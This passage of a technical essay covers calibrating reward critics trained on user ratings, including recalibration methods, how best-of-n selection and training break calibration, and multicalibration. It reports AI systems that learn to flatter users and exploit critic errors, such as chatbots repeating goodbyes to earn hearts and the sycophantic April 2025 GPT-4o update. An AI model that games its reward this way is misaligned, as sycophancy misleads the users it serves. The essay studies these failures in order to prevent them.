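Theory favours isotonic regression over Platt scaling, the opposite of what small samples suggest. Rossellini and colleagues prove that after isotonic regression on n ratings, the cutoff calibration error (the largest total error over any range of scores) is at most

(30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The result holds for any critic and any population of users, even if the true approval rate sometimes falls as the score rises. Platt scaling has no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues construct a case with only four possible scores in which Platt scaling leaves the critic miscalibrated even with infinite data, because no S-shaped curve passes through the true approval rates.

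Platt scaling also changes nothing in the earlier three-group example, where scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 had approval rates of 35%, 40% and 75%, so the ECE stays at nearly seven points. Isotonic regression would recover all three rates with enough ratings, because the true rates rise with the score.

The guarantee is not useful for a small sample. At 95% confidence, the bound on the error is about 35/√n, which is 3.5 for 100 ratings, even though the error can never exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only after about 1,250 ratings and reaches 0.05 after about 500,000. In the example, Platt scaling leaves a seven-point error because its curve has the wrong shape, but the chance error from fitting the curve to 100 ratings is about as large. The wrong shape becomes the main problem only with several hundred ratings or more.

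### An experiment with 100 labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI tested Platt scaling at this sample size on their own judge, a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. They split each dataset in half at random 20 times, fitted the correction on a small number of labels from one half, and measured the results on the other. The labels record whether an answer or a reasoning step was correct, and none came from user ratings.

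Their best result is for individual steps in mathematical solutions. With 100 labels, the ECE fell from 0.073 to 0.011 and the Brier score from 0.051 to 0.041. But each label appears to cover a whole solution, and solutions averaged about five steps, so the fit probably used nearly 500 judgements. The task was also unusually easy for the judge. The judge's AUC was 0.97, which leaves little randomness in the labels once the score is known.

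Their results for whole answers are a better guide to user ratings. With 100 labels, the judge had an AUC of 0.81, a Brier score of 0.184 and an ECE of 0.058. The formula for chance error gives about 0.06 for a two-parameter fit under these conditions. User approval is usually at least as hard to predict, so a team that fits a Platt correction to 100 ratings should expect an ECE nearer 0.06 than 0.01. That can still be a large improvement. Their comparison reward model, trained only on pairwise preferences, went from an ECE of 0.455 to 0.073.

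They also tested whether a correction fitted on one kind of task works on another. The correction fitted on 1,024 mathematics answers had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of −0.56, so it was almost a pure shift. It lowered a score of 0.9 to 0.85. They then applied it to four other kinds of task without new labels.

| Task | ECE before | ECE with the mathematics fit | ECE with 100 labels from the task |
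|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | – |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | – |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 |

Agnihotri and Kapoor conclude that one correction transfers to every domain except code. But the improvement is modest everywhere, and proportionally it was about as small for instruction following as for code. Code stands out because so much error remained after the correction. Only 74% of the code answers that the judge originally scored above 0.9 were correct, and a small shift can't close that gap. They suggest that a model can't predict which hidden test a program will fail without running it. That would explain poor discrimination, but the judge could still have given lower scores to account for this limit. Calibration on code improved more with 100 labels from code than with 1,024 from another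 domain. When they applied a correction fitted to mathematics to an ordinary language model's answer-token probabilities, the ECE rose in all four domains.

### Why a low ECE proves little

After recalibration, a low ECE is easy to achieve. A function that ignores the critic and gives every response the base rate has an ECE of zero, apart from sampling error. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) includes this baseline in a study of language models that grade work. Always predicting the average human rating put the estimated share of acceptable work within 0.1 points of the truth in the median case, while applying a cutoff to the grading model's raw scores was off by 24 points.

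Such a correction can be detected with the Brier score and log loss. The stretched critic scores two groups of responses at 0.9 and 0.3, but users approve 80% and 40% of them. Platt scaling maps the scores to 0.8 and 0.4, and the constant function maps both to the base rate, 0.6. Both corrections give an ECE of zero, but the Brier score is 0.20 after Platt scaling and 0.24 with the constant. The uncorrected critic's Brier score is 0.21, so replacing its scores with the base rate would make the predictions worse even though the ECE would fall to zero.

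Berta and colleagues rank recalibration methods by how much they lower the Brier score on new data. Recalibration only transforms the classifier's score, so it can't lower the refinement part of the Brier score, and it can raise that part by giving different scores the same value. If the total falls, the calibration part must therefore have fallen by at least as much. In their experiments, binning methods looked good by ECE but often made the Brier score worse.

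Agnihotri and Kapoor's step-level results show how little ECE can distinguish once every method has had the same correction:

| Source of the score, after correction with 100 labels | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Their own judge | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| A reward model trained on reasoning steps | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| An ordinary language model's answer-token probabilities | 0.015 | 0.058 |

The ECEs are nearly equal, but the ordinary language model's Brier score is about 40% higher than that of their own judge.

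For rare events such as hearts, log loss is better than the Brier score to report alongside ECE, because the Brier score hardly changes when a predicted probability is off by a factor of ten. After isotonic regression, however, a single disapproval at a corrected score of 1 makes log loss infinite. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* describes capping scores at 0.999999, which keeps the loss finite, but one such disapproval still adds 13.8 nats to the total and raises the average over 100 ratings by 0.14. With Khan and Misri's cap of 0.98, it adds 3.9 nats to the total.

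## What happens when responses are selected or trained on the score

A recalibrated critic is calibrated for responses like those in the rated sample. Once a team uses the score to pick responses, or trains the policy on it, users see different responses. The same score can then correspond to a different approval rate, even though neither the critic nor the users have changed.

### Calibration depends on the policy

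Suppose a critic scores every flattering response at 0.8. Users approve 95% of these responses on casual prompts but only 35% on technical ones, where they want a working answer. Three quarters of the policy's flattering responses are on casual prompts, so users approve

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80

of them, and the score is calibrated. Training on the score then teaches the policy to flatter on every prompt. If half of all prompts are casual and half technical, approval of flattering responses falls to

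0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.65,

and a score of 0.8 is 15 points too high.

In general, write g for the kind of prompt and c_g(s) for the approval rate at score s on prompts of that kind. Under a policy π, the calibration curve is

c_π(s) = Σ_g P_π(g | s) · c_g(s).

Training changes P_π(g | s), the share of responses with score s that come from each kind of prompt g. The calibration curve stays on the diagonal under every policy only if the critic is calibrated for each kind separately. Variation in the approval rate between kinds of prompt at the same score is called the grouping loss, and it does not harm calibration while the mix stays fixed.

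Training on the score also tends to worsen the mix of responses, because it rewards the policy for producing those that the critic overrates. Suppose the policy's plain answers score 0.6, and users approve 60% of them on both kinds of prompt. On a technical prompt, replacing a plain answer with a flattering one raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers approval from 60% to 35%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of reward models, adds that training can produce responses that were rare or absent in the original data, on which nobody has checked the critic.

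### Choosing the highest of several scores

Selection can cause trouble without any training. The winner's curse is the tendency of a chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favours options whose errors happened to be positive. A calibrated score avoids the curse under two conditions: the candidates are independent of each other, and the choice depends on the scores alone. Independence means that the other candidates' scores carry no information about whether users will approve candidate k, so

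E[Y_k | s_1, …, s_n] = E[Y_k | s_k] = s_k.

This holds whichever candidate has the highest score, so users approve 80% of the winners that score 0.8. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's version of the argument: a Bayesian posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether someone chose the quantity before or after looking at the data.

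If the choice also depends on something else, such as length, the guarantee fails. If a team breaks ties by taking the longest response and users dislike long responses, users will approve less often than the scores predict.

Responses to the same prompt aren't independent. In the flattery example, suppose the original policy flatters on 60% of casual prompts and 20% of technical ones, which gives the three-to-one mix above. The team draws several responses to each prompt and shows the one with the highest score.

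| What users see | Average score | Approval overall | Approval at a score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no selection | 0.68 | 68% | 80% |
| Best of 2 | 0.72 | 70% | 77% |
| Best of 4 | 0.76 | 70% | 72% |
| Best of 8 | 0.78 | 67% | 68% |
| A policy that always flatters | 0.80 | 65% | 65% |

The average score keeps rising, while approval rises slightly and then falls below its starting point. With eight drafts, even a technical prompt has an 83% chance of getting at least one flattering response, which is then selected. The problem would have been visible in the other drafts' scores, because if exactly one of the eight drafts scores 0.8, the prompt is almost certainly technical and the chance of approval is only about 36%.

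*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* describes a similar contrast for repeated yes-or-no experiments. Selection can change the Bayesian answer if all the experiments share one unknown success probability, but not if each has its own, drawn independently.

### Scores that are only unbiased estimates

A score is unbiased if, for a response with a true approval probability of 0.6, its errors average zero. It is calibrated if responses that score 0.6 have an average approval rate of 0.6. Only calibration still holds when the highest-scoring response is selected.

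Suppose eight drafts all have a 60% chance of approval, and each score is unbiased with a random error of about 10 percentage points. The highest score will average 74%, but users will still approve only 60% of the winners. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation of this effect. With three equally good options, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with 30 options the gap is about two standard deviations.

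*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the disappointment can't be negative on average. Let μ be the true values and v the unbiased estimates, let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the one that is truly best. Then

μ_k − v_k ≤ μ_k − v_m ≤ μ_m − v_m.

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second holds because m has the highest true value. The right-hand side averages to zero because m doesn't depend on the estimates.

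Recalibration removes the bias if the drafts are independent. Suppose their true approval rates also vary by about 10 points around 0.6. Half of the variation in the scores is then error, and the calibrated score is 0.6 + 0.5(s − 0.6), where s is the raw score. The best of eight drafts averages 0.80 on the raw score and 0.70 on the calibrated score, which matches its approval rate. The adjustment depends on knowing how much the true rates vary. A team that overestimates this variation will shrink the scores too little and leave part of the bias in place.

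It also has to estimate that variation from the right data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a paper on product experiments, proves that no extra adjustment is needed when true effects and their estimates are drawn and selected together. But estimating the size of effects only from experiments that passed the launch criteria does require an adjustment. Likewise, a team that fits its correction only to winning drafts should not expect it to hold for all drafts.

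The share of positive ratings that a new version of a product receives is an unbiased estimate, so the winner's curse applies again when the best of several versions is chosen by their ratings. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the size of the curse for language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test questions. They compared the gains on that set with the gains on 600 questions not used in the selection.

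| Questions used for selection | Overstatement of changes accepted in the first round | Overstatement of the total gain after 11 to 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.7 points |

The tasks were classification and school mathematics, but a share of correct answers behaves statistically like a share of approvals. A team with a few dozen ratings could therefore see a ten-point improvement that doesn't exist. None of the stricter rules for accepting changes that Hu and Tang tested beat the simple rule over whole runs. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

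### Chatbots trained to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested how training a policy on P[Love], Meta's critic for heart reactions, changes real users' reactions. They trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to P[Love] (0, 0.1 or 0.3), with fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Training repeatedly sampled four responses and updated the policy towards the selected one, so it used the same kind of selection as the table above. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

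| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on the score earned more hearts. The average score rose by 18% and 33%, more than the hearts did, possibly because the policies had begun to exploit the critic's errors. But the 95% confidence intervals for the increase in hearts are about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%, so hearts may have risen as much as the score predicted. The real uncertainty is larger, because the intervals treat every prompt as independent although one user can send many.

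The ratio of the average score to the heart rate also changed little, from about 22 for the baseline to 24 and 23 for the trained versions. The main error was therefore present before training, and these results provide little evidence that training made calibration worse.

The damage is clearer in the chatbots' behavior. Both trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The more heavily trained version responded to gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye and wishing the user a fantastic day. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score, which comes from another reward model, fell by 16% at the higher weight. A perfectly calibrated P[Love] would not have prevented this, because users do leave more hearts on warm farewells.

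Han and colleagues considered the lower of the two weights a good balance. They also suggest, but have not tested, rewarding P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high, which would still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation.

### Calibration measured during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured whether a reward stays calibrated while a policy trains on it. They used their recalibrated judge to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. They had fitted the judge's correction to answers from four other models and did not change it during training. The problems had known answers, so they could check every reward against the truth without giving the policy the result. For comparison, they trained a second policy on answer-token probabilities from an ordinary language model with the same 27-billion-parameter base as the judge. They corrected these probabilities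 with the same labels.

| On 25,600 answers from each training run | Their judge | Ordinary language model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

Both judges scored answers too low on average, and the error stayed roughly constant for all 100 training steps. A policy that was learning to fool the judge would have pushed the average reward up towards the true accuracy and then past it. With rewards from the paper's judge, the policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Using the answer key as the reward gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. The ordinary language model's rewards gave 75.5%, which isn't significantly worse than the result with the paper's judge.

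This is good evidence that calibration can survive training, but the conditions were favourable. The run was short, and the judge was about sixteen times the size of the policy. Flattery also can't make a wrong answer to a mathematics problem correct, whereas it can change whether a user presses thumbs-up.

The judge did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on the 1,758 problems that the original model had solved at most three times in eight attempts. It assigned answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. They attribute this gap to a correction fitted on problems of mixed difficulty. The choice of problems is probably also part of the reason, because keeping problems that the model got wrong is selection by outcome, which can make even a calibrated judge look overconfident.

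The judge still ranked these answers well, with an AUC of 0.89, and the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9 to 10%, so there was again no sign that the policy was exploiting it. The resulting policy scored 74.1% on the test, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but haven't tried it.

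### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

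OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reporting that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

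The usual checks didn't stop the release. The offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and later said this was the wrong decision.

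OpenAI has not said how it turned the clicks into a reward or whether the resulting scores were calibrated. But users in the live test responded well, so a critic could have predicted their thumbs-up correctly and still favoured the update. As with hearts, the problem seems to be mainly the choice of event to reward. More ratings of the same kind would have allowed a more precise estimate of users' immediate reactions, but would not have revealed the harm. OpenAI has since promised to let qualitative concerns about behaviour block a release even when live tests look good.

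### Fresh ratings and refitting

To check whether the score is still calibrated, a team needs ratings of a random sample of the responses users now see. In the flattery example, about 60 ratings of responses scored 0.8 give an 80% chance of detecting that approval has fallen to 65%. Detecting a fall of five points would take about 500 ratings. The team has to collect new ratings for each new policy and whenever it changes the number of drafts it chooses from.

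Old ratings can help if the team knows what has changed. With 100 old ratings of flattering responses, 75 on casual prompts and 25 on technical ones, it can calculate the approval rate for each kind of prompt and average the two rates with equal weight. This estimates the new policy's 65% approval rate with a standard error of about 5 points. The method works only if the new policy's flattery resembles the old policy's. For example, ratings of ordinary farewells would be little help in estimating approval of a chatbot that says goodbye on every turn.

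The team can then refit its correction so that 0.8 becomes 0.65. This makes the score a correct probability again, but it doesn't remove the incentive to flatter. Plain answers still score 0.60, so the policy gets a higher reward for flattering even on technical prompts, where users prefer the plain answer by 60% to 35%.

To check the result of each refit, the team needs a new set of ratings. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, where a system sets a series of cutoffs and each one determines which cases reach the next. If the scores never change, the system can safely reuse one set of labelled cases at every stage, as long as it follows a strict rule about which cases to keep. If it refits the scores using earlier cases, those cases are no longer comparable with new ones, and reusing them can break the guarantee.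 Collecting new cases at each stage restores the guarantee but requires more labels with every stage. As a compromise, Yang and colleagues reuse cases between refits and collect a new set only after each refit.

Their theorems concern successive decisions about the same case, not a policy that changes over time, but the same caution applies to a critic. A team that uses 100 ratings for each refit and 100 for each check would need 1,000 ratings for five rounds. Cross-fitting can reduce the number needed within a round, but ratings from before the policy changed can't replace fresh ones.

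### Calibration within groups

Separate corrections for casual and technical prompts would solve both problems in the flattery example. Flattering responses would score 0.95 on casual prompts and 0.35 on technical ones. Those scores would stay calibrated for any mix of casual and technical prompts, and training would not teach the policy to flatter on technical prompts, because a plain answer would score higher there, at 0.60.

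Multicalibration extends this idea to a whole collection of groups, which can overlap. Groups can depend on anything the critic reads, such as the topic, the user's language or whether the response says goodbye. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the error as the largest value, over all groups g, of

Σ_v |E[1{case is in g} · 1{score = v} · (v − Y)]|.

For each group, this adds up the absolute values of the average errors at each score. An error in a rare group adds little to the total. Under the original policy, flattering responses to technical prompts made up 10% of all responses and scored 45 points too high, so the error for technical prompts was 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.045. When the policy flatters everywhere, they make up 50%, and the error rises to 0.225. A team that expects training to make a rare kind of response common needs a much lower error for that group than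 the overall figure suggests.

Checking a small number of known groups can take few ratings. Ten ratings of flattering responses to technical prompts would usually be enough to detect a gap of 45 points. For a fixed number of groups, the ratings needed to reach an error of ε grow as 1/ε², the same rate as for calibration without groups. The simple method that achieves this rate sorts cases by which groups they belong to and estimates an approval rate for each combination. Five overlapping yes-or-no groups can produce 32 combinations, so even 100 ratings per combination would total 3,200.

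The number of ratings needed grows faster if the number of groups can increase as the target error ε shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that it must then grow as 1/ε³ in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. A weaker guarantee, calibrated multiaccuracy, requires the scores to be calibrated overall and the average error in each group to be close to zero. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, November 2026) shows that this guarantee needs fewer ratings, especially if the critic may add some randomness to its scores.

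| Guarantee | Growth in ratings needed | Increase when the target error halves |
|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration, or calibration in a fixed number of groups | ε^(−2) | 4 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, with random scores | ε^(−5/2) | 5.7 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, without random scores | ε^(−8/3) | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration with a growing number of groups | ε^(−3) | 8 times |

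The weaker guarantee would catch the flattery problem, because the scores on technical prompts are too high on average. It would miss the problem if the critic also scored plain technical answers about 11 points too low, since the two errors would cancel within the group. Flattering answers would still score too high relative to plain ones, and a policy could exploit the difference.

These rates describe worst cases and leave out constant factors, so a team can't use them to calculate exactly how many ratings to collect. With a few hundred ratings, a team can realistically correct the scores for two or three broad groups. It should choose groups that training is likely to affect, such as technical prompts, emotional conversations or responses that end a conversation. Reading the critic's highest-scoring responses before training is an easy way to find such groups. Han and colleagues could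 have identified farewells this way, because their critic's highest-scoring responses already included many of them.
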